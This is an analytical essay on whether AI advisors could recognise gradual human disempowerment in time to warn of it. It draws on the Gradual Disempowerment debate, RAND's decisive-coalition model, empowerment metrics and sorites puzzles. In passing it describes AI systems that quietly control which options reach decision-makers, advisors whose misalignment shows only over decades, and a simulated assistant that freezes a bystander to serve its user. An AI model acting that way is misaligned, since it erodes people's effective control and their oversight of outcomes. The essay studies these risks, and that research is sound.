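# Whether AI advisors could recognize gradual human disempowerment in time to warn

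## What is gradual disempowerment, and why might AI advisors be expected to warn of it?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace people in work and in decisions. Nobody seizes power, and there is no particular day on which people lose it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt either with people who misuse AI, for instance to make bioweapons, or with AI systems that pursue their own aims and move abruptly to take control. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a path to a similar loss of control that needs no sudden jump in what AI can do.

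The argument for gradual disempowerment starts from why large institutions serve people at all. People influence them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, which gives them a reason to serve people even when no one is trying to influence them. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. An institution that treats those people badly enough stops functioning. If AI can supply the labour and the thought, institutions no longer need people, and only votes and purchases are left to keep them serving people.

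David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a coauthor of the paper, explained the mechanisms in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that hiring a person has costs besides the wage, and that these can exceed what the person adds. Economists tend to object that there is always more useful work to do, and that comparative advantage guarantees some wage at which a person is worth hiring, which Duvenaud accepts in principle. But firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he expects adults to end up in roughly that position, where a hospital would look reckless if it put a human surgeon in charge of an operation.

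Duvenaud claims that Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last two or three hundred years largely because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. A government whose revenue and military strength come from machines has less reason to educate its citizens or share power with them. In the past, a group with ruinous customs also tended to die out or copy its neighbours. (Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex.) That pressure on culture is weaker in a rich world with something close to a single global culture, and machines that produce culture and talk to each other could keep ideas circulating whether or not those ideas are good for people.

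Competition makes gradual disempowerment hard to stop. A firm or country that keeps people involved for their own sake gives up some speed and output, and rivals that don't keep people involved can overtake it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks while their lives may keep improving, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because it could come with fast growth and better services. As a hypothetical example, suppose people direct 90 percent of an economy's output today and 30 percent of the output of an economy ten times as large in twenty years. The output they direct would more than triple even though their share fell by two-thirds, so someone who looked only at incomes would see two decades of great improvement.

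People disagree about whether a relative loss of power is bad at all. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, noted that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people think the decline of the aristocracy was bad. Duvenaud, replying to a similar suggestion, said that if people change their values to favour whoever controls the future, any takeover becomes desirable by definition. This moral dispute also matters in practice, because an advisor that watched only for dissatisfaction would find nothing wrong in a society whose values had changed along with its loss of power.

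Whether all humans would lose power is also disputed. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he labels very rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that wages may disappear. But he argues that people would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them, and that governments could tax whatever AI earns. So he expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though AI alignment is solved are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

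Kulveit's reply distinguishes nominal influence, the formal right to decide, from effective influence, the power to change outcomes by deciding differently. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. AI systems may also collect income in people's names while those people have little say in its use, much as the British tax authority collects revenue in the name of a king who no longer controls it. If Kulveit is right, ownership records would still look normal long after the owners had lost effective influence.

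### The case for expecting a warning

An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult about the consequences of their choices. Its principal is the person or body it serves, and it is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. An intent-aligned advisor can still misjudge those consequences, just as an honest doctor can misjudge an illness.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the case for such advisors in an exchange of comments with Kulveit and David Krueger, another of the paper's coauthors. Duvenaud called Greenblatt's argument an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. Greenblatt assumes "single-single" alignment, meaning that developers can align one AI system to one person, and that the resulting systems are wise. He argues that people will then train AI systems to give advice and ask them where various ways of governing a company or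 a country would lead. If the advisors forecast that a structure would leave humans with no power, people will pick a different one. Greenblatt is very sceptical that people would have good advisors and never get around to asking them.

The argument works even if people are selfish. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their positions, so they have reason to ask whether they would lose them under a proposed change. Greenblatt accepts AI systems running entire organisations, as long as somebody asks an honest one how that will turn out. If a few organisations did escape human control, advisors would make this clear to everybody else, who could then use the courts. He adds that the argument is not airtight. He sets aside problems that people can solve only by acting together, and he allows that a general scramble for power could in principle leave every human with almost nothing,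 though he doesn't find a plausible case for this in the paper.

Davidson applies the same reasoning to the most powerful people. By his count, a few dozen people control the dominant states and the leading AI companies. If researchers have solved alignment, those people can have truthful superintelligent assistants that tell them their current actions lead to catastrophe. Davidson finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of the AI laboratories could lose their power without being warned.

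He also argues that a coup or an AI takeover may become visible only when it is too late to respond, which is why he considers work on those risks urgent. He thinks people could study a gradual loss as it starts to play out, with powerful AI to help, and respond much better than they could today, so most of the work on it can wait.

Duvenaud largely agrees that AI advisors are promising. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked him why aligned AI systems wouldn't simply warn everyone, he called this possibility "the biggest reason for hope", but said the systems would need to be good at forecasting what is actually good for people.

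Greenblatt and Davidson rely on somewhat different abilities. Greenblatt's advisor has to forecast the consequences of an arrangement that nobody has tried, so it has no data on the result. Davidson's point about slowness relies on the advisor observing the traces of a process already under way. An advisor could have one ability without the other. Social forecasts might be worthless beyond a few years even where the data on the present are excellent, and a very good monitor might confirm a loss only after people could no longer reverse it. The case for advisors is strongest when they have both abilities, because early signs can rule out some forecasts and a decent forecast can help an advisor decide what to monitor.

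### Would the advisors know?

Greenblatt's argument depends heavily on the word "wise". Kulveit objected that the idea of an AI system both wise and aligned to a single person is incoherent. Another participant, trying to reconstruct Kulveit's position, offered an argument that is easier to assess. It holds that companies will build the AI systems that are profitable, and that these could be far better than people at most commercial tasks but still weak at messy questions for which training data and current training methods prepare them poorly. How a civilisation loses control of its own institutions might be one of those questions.

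The same participant also set out the opposing view. On this view, if a system that deserves the name of artificial general intelligence can't notice the problem and tell people to stop, then people can't notice it either and should work on something more tractable. This may be sound advice on research priorities, but it fails as a defence of the advisor argument, because nobody can warn of a loss that neither people nor machines can foresee.

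The likelihood of a gap of this kind depends largely on whether skill carries over from questions with checkable answers to questions without them. Davidson sketches a world in which AI systems are increasingly reliable wherever someone can verify the answer, but play down more distant risks. He doubts this will happen, partly because truthfulness on checkable matters "might well generalise". Even if it does, an advisor can honestly report a poor estimate. Advice on a tax return can be checked within a year or so, but advice on whether a civil service reform will leave citizens with less say in thirty years can't be checked in time to train on. Practice on tax returns may therefore do little to improve advice about such reforms.

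A related worry, on the reconstruction of Kulveit's view, is that developers could build systems that are, as far as anyone can tell, perfectly aligned with human preferences, but whose misalignment appears only over longer timescales. For example, an advisor might slightly underrate the slow harms of taking people out of institutions. It wouldn't be lying in any single answer, and its users would have no complaint about its record so far, but five good years would give them little evidence about how good its advice would be in the thirtieth.

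Someone else in the exchange answered that gradual progress in alignment can still be fast, so the period of hidden flaws might last only months or a few years. Davidson similarly hopes that millions of AI systems will work on alignment for years, at more than a hundred times human speed, while disempowerment is under way. He therefore expects a half-aligned state to be unstable, because systems aligned enough to help will soon make their successors better aligned. This is a serious reply for any flaw that researchers can test for in a laboratory. But if the flaw is misjudging what happens to a society over decades, faster research helps only to the extent that simulations or old data can replace decades of observation.

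In what he marks as especially rough thoughts, Davidson also considers why powerful people who had realised what was going on would fail to coordinate. One answer he tries out is that the outcome may be "unclear even to superintelligent AIs". He doesn't develop this or give it much weight, but the concession matters because in his main argument the assistants tell their users what will happen.

It already looks unclear how the coupling between the economy, culture and the state will play out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one feed losses in the others. A coauthor of the paper, commenting on Davidson's notes, wrote that the coupling could easily make all three worse, and worried most that people would come to believe it is good to hand power to AI as fast as possible. Davidson replied that the paper had left him unsure why the three wouldn't keep each other healthy, given that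 they start out in reasonable shape. He reasoned that people who keep their economic power would keep their hold on culture and the state as a result. They agree that the links exist but disagree about whether the links spread losses or prevent them. An advisor would need to know which effect to expect, and how strong it is, before it could tell a government whether a small loss will fade or grow.

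A comment under Davidson's post suggests it is more plausible that AI advisors would fail to warn people of relative disempowerment, or of a future much worse than it could have been, than of everyone dying. That seems right, because it is clear what a forecast of mass death means, whereas calling a future "worse than it could have been" requires comparing it with one that nobody will ever observe.

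Whether an advisor warns of disempowerment may also depend on whose power it considers. Kulveit expects the AI systems inside institutions to be aligned to the institutions, and he thinks that even now the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves it more than directs it. Davidson asks why such people wouldn't see this coming and change the system's goals. Yet his own attempt at the strongest version of the disempowerment story contains a reason. People take actions that raise their own share of control relative to other people while lowering the share that humanity holds as a whole. If a shareholder and all of their competitors each ask an advisor whether they will lose power relative to the others, every advisor can truthfully say no while humanity's total share falls, because nobody has asked about it.

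### What a timely warning requires

Even a knowledgeable advisor would help only if people asked it, it answered frankly, and they heeded its answer.

Krueger doubts that leaders will ask AI advisors where things are heading. He thinks that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes hours or weeks to let its people think over a decision is committing suicide. Greenblatt answered that leaders could hand over the decisions and still ask an advisor where it was all heading. Kulveit imagines a polite advisor that frankly confirms the trajectory and says that the government needs massive reform, but then declines to help because its overseers work for that government. Frank advice may also be hard to recognise. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber assumes that AI advisors will produce good answers, but worries that nobody will be able to validate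 them, or that the advisors will give people convincing arguments for what they already believe.

Krueger proposed a small model that bears on whether people would heed a warning. Two teams of humans and AI compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to maximise power. Team B tells its AI to do the same, provided that Team B's humans stay in charge. Krueger predicts that Team A survives but its humans are no longer in power, even though nothing in the model is hidden from anyone.

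Greenblatt disputed this handicap. If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete just as hard as A's and let B's humans decide later how to use what it gains, so B has close to a 50 percent chance of winning. If alignment is unsolved, B has to pause to work on it. Suppose B's initial lead is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, and a one-month pause gives B an even chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than one month, which has a probability of 2/6, so its chance of winning is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6. That is about a third of its chance when alignment is solved, but Greenblatt regards this as a one-time setback, while Krueger expects the disadvantage to continue.

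Duvenaud asks whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and he isn't certain of the answer. To illustrate the bad case, he imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city, with human representatives who sincerely argue for them. The representatives can see what is happening but lose anyway, because they can't always take part in creating wealth as freely as other humans do. Eventually, even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land.

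All of these are questions about institutions and incentives, and they come up only if the advisor has something true to report. For that, five things have to hold:

1. There is a definition of the loss. It has to settle whether a falling share counts when living standards rise, whether power concentrated in a few people counts, and how effective influence differs from the nominal kind.
2. There is a measure, meaning some set of indicators that moves when effective influence moves, and a baseline to compare it with that doesn't itself drift.
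3. The advisor can detect the change. It has to tell a real decline from ordinary fluctuation, including a decline made of steps that each look harmless, without raising so many false alarms that its warnings carry no information.
4. The advisor can forecast where the change leads, since a dip that will correct itself calls for a different response from one that feeds on itself.
5. Enough lead time remains between the warning and the point of no return, the stage after which people could no longer recover what they had lost.

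The last condition ties the others together. Say the loss starts at time *s*, the point of no return comes at time *T*, and people need a period *r* to reverse course once they have the warning. An advisor that relies on observation alone can't speak until the data show the change, which takes a detection delay *d*. Its warning is in time only if

*s* + *d* + *r* ≤ *T*.

As a hypothetical example, if people have twenty years between the start of the loss and the point of no return, and need eight years to rebuild the institutions concerned, the data must show the loss within the first twelve. A slow process helps by making *T* later, which Davidson relies on, but it can also make warning harder, because slower change is usually harder to tell from noise and so increases *d*. An advisor with a good forecast can avoid this delay by warning before *s*.

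The advisor would also have to estimate *T*. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely course is gradual disempowerment until machines make up much of the military or people have lost most of their connection to state institutions, followed by something fast, such as a coup. In that case, an advisor that extrapolated from the slow trend would set *T* too late.

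## What would an advisor have to measure?

To judge how near people are to a point of no return, an advisor would have to measure how much influence they have now. Nominal influence is easy to count because electoral rolls, share registers and organisation charts list who may vote, who owns a company and who signs for it. These records don't show effective influence, which depends on what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

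Suppose a town council has approved an AI-drafted budget every year for ten years. The councillors may have liked the drafts and been ready to reject a bad one. Or perhaps nobody at the town hall could write a budget any more, and rejecting a draft would have brought the same one back a month later. The minutes would look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, an advisor would have to know what happens after the council rejects a draft, but the council has never rejected one.

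Social scientists do estimate how much influence voters have on policy, for instance by comparing districts where a party narrowly won with districts where it narrowly lost. Similar policies in both could mean that voters have lost influence. They could also mean that voters have so much influence that it hardly matters who wins, because both parties adopt similar policies to compete for the same voters in the middle. Duvenaud, talking to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, predicted a worse kind of convergence, in which competitive pressure forces whichever party wins to disempower the population. An advisor couldn't distinguish the two kinds of convergence using only election results and policies. It could check whether policy changes when public opinion does, though this helps less if AI systems have also shaped that opinion.

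Duvenaud thinks that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are still very vague. To make them precise, someone has to define what it means for a group to want something, then work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. He doubts that even the fraction of people in work is the right thing to ask about. It's fairly clear what an employee asking for a pay rise wants and whether they got it, but a country wants many incompatible things at once, so it's much less clear what would count as getting its way.

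### Indicators of what AI does

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. For culture, they propose tracking the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people, and the number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security services.

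AI's share of GDP would measure how much of an economy's income AI earns, but not who directs that income. If people own the AI systems and decide what the systems produce, they could keep their influence even when the share is high. The share could also fall while AI takes over more work, because GDP values work at its price. Suppose AI systems draft 1,000 contracts at $10 each, and a year later draft 20,000 at ten cents each. Their output has grown twentyfold, but their income has dropped from $10,000 to $2,000.

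The fraction of corporate decisions that AI makes doesn't show whether people still control the company. A founder who sets the aims, reads the results and can replace the system may direct a company closely even if AI makes 99 percent of its decisions, while a board that signs every decision itself may have no idea how to reach a different one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, makes a similar criticism of many proposed metrics, since everyone might use AI to write all their code without being disempowered in any important sense, and many would be pleased to have so much work done for them.

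In culture, counting songs by who made them leaves out who selected them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that human creators may increasingly cater to AI audiences, as some already cater to recommendation algorithms, and their songs would still count as human. Conversely, a director with a precise vision might use AI for every frame of a film and get exactly the film they wanted. The forum post's criterion is whether artists can realise a particular vision, and it suggests that prompting current AI is closer to curation.

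Legislative complexity is meant as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. But most citizens can't follow a 900-page statute today, and a good AI explainer might leave them better informed about a longer one, though dependent on the explainer. Kulveit and colleagues also list the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes. This item is the closest to effective influence, which is what an advisor wants to know about, but it doesn't include a way to measure it.

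Indicators of AI's share also often rest on the assumption that AI gains whatever influence people lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this needn't be so. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so AI can reduce people's control merely by disrupting what they rely on. If automated trading made a market so erratic that no firm could plan, every firm would lose some control without any AI system gaining it.

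Low readings on these indicators would still be quite informative. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, requires AI to replace people on a large scale, so if AI's part in decisions, spending and culture all stayed small, an advisor could rule most of it out. High readings are much harder to interpret, because they fit both a population with excellent tools and one that has lost control of events. Kulveit and colleagues list the distinction between augmenting people and displacing them as an open research question.

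They also concede that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points". A thermometer can be calibrated against the freezing and boiling points of water, but there is no known society in which people demonstrably have full influence, or none, to calibrate an index against. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, argues that the whole framework depends on an estimate of how well institutions serve people today, and that if the estimate is wrong, everything that follows from it needs to be re-examined. An advisor could partly avoid the problem by tracking only changes, but it would then know that an indicator had fallen by a tenth without knowing whether people had much influence left to lose.

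### Who can still carry a decision

Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, analyse the structure of decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint choice. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle the outcome whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AI systems.

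To illustrate, take a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Now let AI systems replace the human members one at a time:

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The smallest winning coalition always has three members, and there are always ten such coalitions, so the change shows only in who belongs to them. When two of the five members are AIs, people can still win without an AI vote, but only if all three of them agree. When three members are AIs, the two remaining people need at least one AI vote to win.

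Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. A second pathway is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have any role in the decision. If the committee of five people shrank to three, every minimal coalition would still consist entirely of people but would have two members instead of three, so the change would be visible only in the coalitions' size.

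The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux offer this state as a target for monitoring, so that an observer could judge how far a process is from reaching it. The observer would also have to consider the coalition's composition, because a human jury that requires unanimity also has just one minimal coalition, the whole jury, and AI has not disempowered it.

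A raw count like the one in the table can also be badly misleading in a large body. In a chamber of 100 that needs 51 votes, replacing one member with an AI system eliminates 51 percent of the people-only minimal coalitions, since each member belongs to 51 percent of them. Replacing ten members eliminates more than 99.9 percent. Yet the remaining 90 people could still pass anything that 51 of them supported, so an advisor that warned of disempowerment because the count fell would be raising a false alarm.

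The count also leaves out how the AI members vote, because the coalitions in the table are the same whether those members vote independently or together. In the earlier committee of five with three AI members, if everyone votes by tossing a coin, a given human member's vote decides the outcome whenever the other four split evenly, which happens with probability 6/16. But if the three AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, the other four can never split evenly, and the probability is zero.

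The third pathway in the model is agenda control, in which AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. This can happen even when every committee member is human. Suppose five people must choose between plans A, B and C. Two rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. An AI system that puts only two plans on the shortlist therefore chooses the winner. It can leave out C to get A, leave out A to get B, or leave out B to get C. In each case, all ten people-only coalitions remain, and a majority sincerely prefers the winning plan to the other plan on the shortlist.

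This example also illustrates Duvenaud's difficulty. The committee as a group has no favorite plan, so an advisor couldn't measure the committee's influence by checking whether it got what it wanted.

In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux called agenda control "practically invisible" because people never learn about the options that AI left out. An advisor with access to the system could see more by logging the options the system dropped or asking a separate team to draw up its own list. Judging whether an omission is harmful is harder, because all filtering removes something and some filtering is useful, as when a clerk discards unlawful proposals for a committee. The most important test seems to be whether members can find out what was removed and put it back.

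Boudreaux's suggested warning signs are trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of tasks an AI system has authority over. Organisations could record these now, but fewer overrides could mean better recommendations. If a system's error rate drops from 10 percent to 2 percent, a careful supervisor should override it less. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes a more direct test, which is to send supervisors some decisions they ought to flag and see whether they do. Ordinary records lack such cases, so this test comes close to measuring effective influence. A commenter on the post replied that such tests would concentrate on expected failures. They could miss supervisors who spot the problem but do nothing because they fear liability, or who respond too slowly.

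Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic governance and the military. They also recommend testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making. Requiring a minimum could make human presence a less reliable measure. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on how systems take influence from their participants, cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A company that must keep three people in every decisive coalition could hire three people who will agree with the software. RAND is developing "agency audits" for new AI models. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that there had been no way to assess what deploying a model does to human agency, although developers routinely test for cyber and biological risks.

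### Influence as information

A committee has known members and a voting rule. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, such as markets and culture, has neither, so an advisor would need a measure that works without them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn by trial and error, use one called empowerment. It measures how strongly an agent's actions shape the state of the world some steps later:

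*E*(*s*) = *I*(*A*; *S* | *s*)

Here *s* is the present state, *A* is the agent's next few actions, *S* is the state after them, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that learning *A* reveals about *S*. Suppose someone is equally likely to press any of four buttons. If each leads to a different outcome, their empowerment is two bits. If the buttons work in pairs, it is one bit, and if all four lead to the same outcome, it is zero, however freely the person presses them. (The original definition takes the highest value that the agent could achieve; the version here uses how the agent actually behaves.)

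*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment to measure how a bystander is affected when an AI assistant helps somebody else. The study simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they get there. The assistant can move the boxes that block their way, and its training rewards it only for helping the user. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if its total empowerment over a run was lower with the trained assistant than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

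They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained assistants in two ways. One kind maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The bystander lost empowerment in this share of layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
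| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both kinds of assistant face the same layouts in each row, so the differences in the last two rows come from the assistant's objective. The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other kind already assumes that the bystander moves randomly when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it has less reason to interfere. More ability didn't always mean more harm, which is a reason not to use AI capability as a proxy for human loss.

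The experiment shows that an assistant can disempower a bystander without anyone intending harm, just by doing what it was trained to do for its user. It provides little evidence of how often this happens outside a grid, and its rates depend on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In some layouts, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. If Yang and colleagues had instead used having no assistant as the baseline, they would have found no loss in these layouts, since bystanders can't move boxes. So even in a fully specified toy world, whether the bystander has lost anything depends on the baseline someone chooses.

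Formal empowerment also doesn't account for whether people know what their actions will do. The forum post on measuring disempowerment imagines an AI system that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. The person's formal empowerment is huge because the buttons have enormous effects, but they can't use them to do what they intend. The post suggests also looking at how well people can predict a system's behaviour. Another commenter compared a piano with software that edits sound waves directly. The software can produce any sound, but the piano is more useful to someone who wants to compose.

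Measuring influence in bits also leaves out how important a decision is. Choosing freely among 1,000 shades of paint gives a person about ten bits of influence over the colour of a wall, while deciding whether a country goes to war gives one bit.

### Could a better advisor settle which measure matters?

None of these measures currently extends to a whole society. Empowerment is already intractable to compute exactly in complicated environments. Researchers have approximations, but Yang and colleagues list continuous and partly observable settings as future work. The difficulty with the coalition measures is establishing who can settle an outcome in a market or a culture, where there is no rule to look up, rather than doing the arithmetic afterward.

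A far more capable advisor would have better approximations. But to calculate a population's empowerment, it would have to forecast what would happen if people took actions that they could take but mostly won't, including how officials, companies and other AI systems would respond. If such forecasts are poor, the measure will be poor too, so an advisor can't use it to make up for weak foresight. Small parts of that empowerment are easier to measure, because the advisor can test a hospital's override procedure or a ministry's ability to reject a draft by trying them.

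The remaining difficulty is deciding what to value. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but it lowered the user's rewards. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. An advisor to a society would have to weigh citizens against officials, the living against the unborn, and influence over a school timetable against influence over the army.

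Chin and colleagues likewise treat control as relative to who has it and at what level. A manager who hands over all scheduling loses control of the diary but may gain control of the company. *AI for Human Agency*, a pilot project on measurement, distinguishes three losses: the ability to follow how decisions are made, the ability to decide without AI, and any real impact on outcomes. People can have one of these losses without another, since they might follow every decision and be unable to change any of them. A commenter on the forum post asked whether the people in the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's novels, are empowered, or pets, or both, since they live splendidly but have no actual power over the machine Minds. It's hard to see how more data about the Culture would answer this.

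Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats the meaning of human disempowerment as a philosophical question that comes before estimates of how likely it is. I think this is right for a single overall score, which no amount of intelligence could make neutral, but it matters less for a warning. Once a principal says what they care about, such as voters' ability to remove a government, finding the indicators that best predict its loss is an empirical problem, and a superhuman advisor might be very good at it. The advisor could also report several measures side by side. If they all fell together, people wouldn't need to agree on the weights to know that something was wrong. The advisor would find it harder to say whether a rise in local influence and a fall in national influence amounted to a loss.

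### The trackers so far

Existing trackers mostly measure AI adoption or the health of democracy. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website prompted by the gradual disempowerment argument, gathers indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, alongside recent news. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes a country index that combines AI indicators with ordinary democracy indicators, so an authoritarian state scores worse than a democracy with the same AI capability. When a country lacks data for an indicator, the index leaves that indicator out of the country's score. This is understandable, but a government could then stop publishing unfavorable figures without any direct penalty.

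The forecasting platform Metaculus has the most developed tools. In a Metaculus index, an author chooses questions about the future, gives each a weight, and decides whether a "yes" should move the index up or down. Forecasters' answers then combine into one number. The index is forward-looking and its value judgments are visible, but they are still the author's. Metaculus announced its AI Diffusion Index in July 2025 to monitor AI's expansion across society. In a question from the community behind that index, Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), forecasters predict how many leaders will call that deployment "mature" in 2029. The answer will provide a good deal of information about adoption but almost none about whether those leaders could still run their companies differently. Metaculus also has a Labor Automation Forecasting Hub,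 which its chief executive, Deger Turan, presented in a podcast with Kevin Frazier, *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (Frazier and Turan, 2026).

Turan is also a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and in August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that Turan and some others were trying to make a Gradual Disempowerment Index. There is no public sign that it has launched. It wasn't among the three indexes Metaculus listed in July 2026: the AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions; an index of readiness for artificial general intelligence in 2030, with eight; and a U.S. Democracy Threat Index, with 40, which Metaculus built with the political scientists of Bright Line Watch. The AI Diffusion Index is presumably a separate project, because Metaculus had announced it about five weeks before Duvenaud spoke.

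## Can a loss be recognized when every step looks harmless?

Even if someone finished the index that existing trackers lack, and it measured effective influence correctly, people could still hand over their influence in portions so small that no single reading looked alarming. Philosophers have studied this kind of problem for more than two thousand years, usually through the example of a heap of grain that loses one grain at a time.

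One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain can't turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap either. This is the sorites paradox (from the Greek word for heap), which probably goes back to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument works for any word that is true at one end of an ordered series and false at the other, as long as neighbouring items barely differ. "Under human control" seems to be such a term. A country where people make every public decision is under human control, and handing one more decision to an AI system can't end that control. By the same reasoning, a country where people make no public decisions would be under human control too.

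In a version called the forced march, a questioner leads a speaker along the series and demands a verdict on each item. An AI advisor whose principal consults it before every delegation is in much the same position. It has just approved one delegation, so it has little ground for objecting to the next, which is almost identical.

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990, reprinted 1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn described a related problem about what to do. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1000, and he can't feel any difference between adjacent settings. Each week he may try out the settings and compare them, then return the dial to where it was. He can leave it there or advance it by one for $10,000. Apart from these trials, he may never turn it back. Each advance looks worth taking, since he gets the money and can't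 feel the change. After 1000 advances, a little over 19 years, he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to zero.

The self-torturer's weekly trials show him exactly how the high settings feel, so an advisor could tell him nothing new about where turning up the dial leads. He reaches those settings because each week he asks only whether one more setting is worth $10,000.

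A gradual loss can combine difficulties that need different remedies. A step can be too small to notice. People can notice a step and still have good reason to take it. There may also be no particular step at which the loss begins.

### Steps too small to notice

The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button once. Each press raises the current on a thousand victims by too little for any of them to feel the difference. Together, the presses cause the victims severe pain.

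Parfit argued, against one possible defense of the torturers, that pain can get worse even if the sufferer couldn't notice the change. His argument has the structure of the sorites. If pain couldn't get worse unnoticeably, the pain after one press would be no worse than before, the pain after two would be no worse than after one, and so on up to a thousand. If "no worse than" carries over from each comparison to the next, the victims would be no worse off at the end than at the start, which is absurd. Parfit thought that even people who reject his conclusion should accept that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people shouldn't ignore such acts, but calls Parfit's main arguments highly questionable, including his appeal to unnoticeable changes in pain.

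Much of this dispute does not apply to influence. People can certainly lose the power to change a decision without feeling anything, whereas it is debatable whether there can be pain that nobody notices. For example, councillors who approve an AI-drafted budget every year may have lost the power to change it some time ago.

Records can also reveal differences too small to feel. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) connects Quinn's puzzle to tiny harms spread over many people, suggested having the self-torturer try the settings in different orders and describe each one. In an example from Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, he calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent, which would be evidence of a difference he can't feel. Confirming a gap that small would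 take tens of thousands of trials at each setting, whereas he could tell setting 0 from setting 900 in a single trial. Because larger differences are easier to detect, an advisor can compare this year with a year long past instead of with last month.

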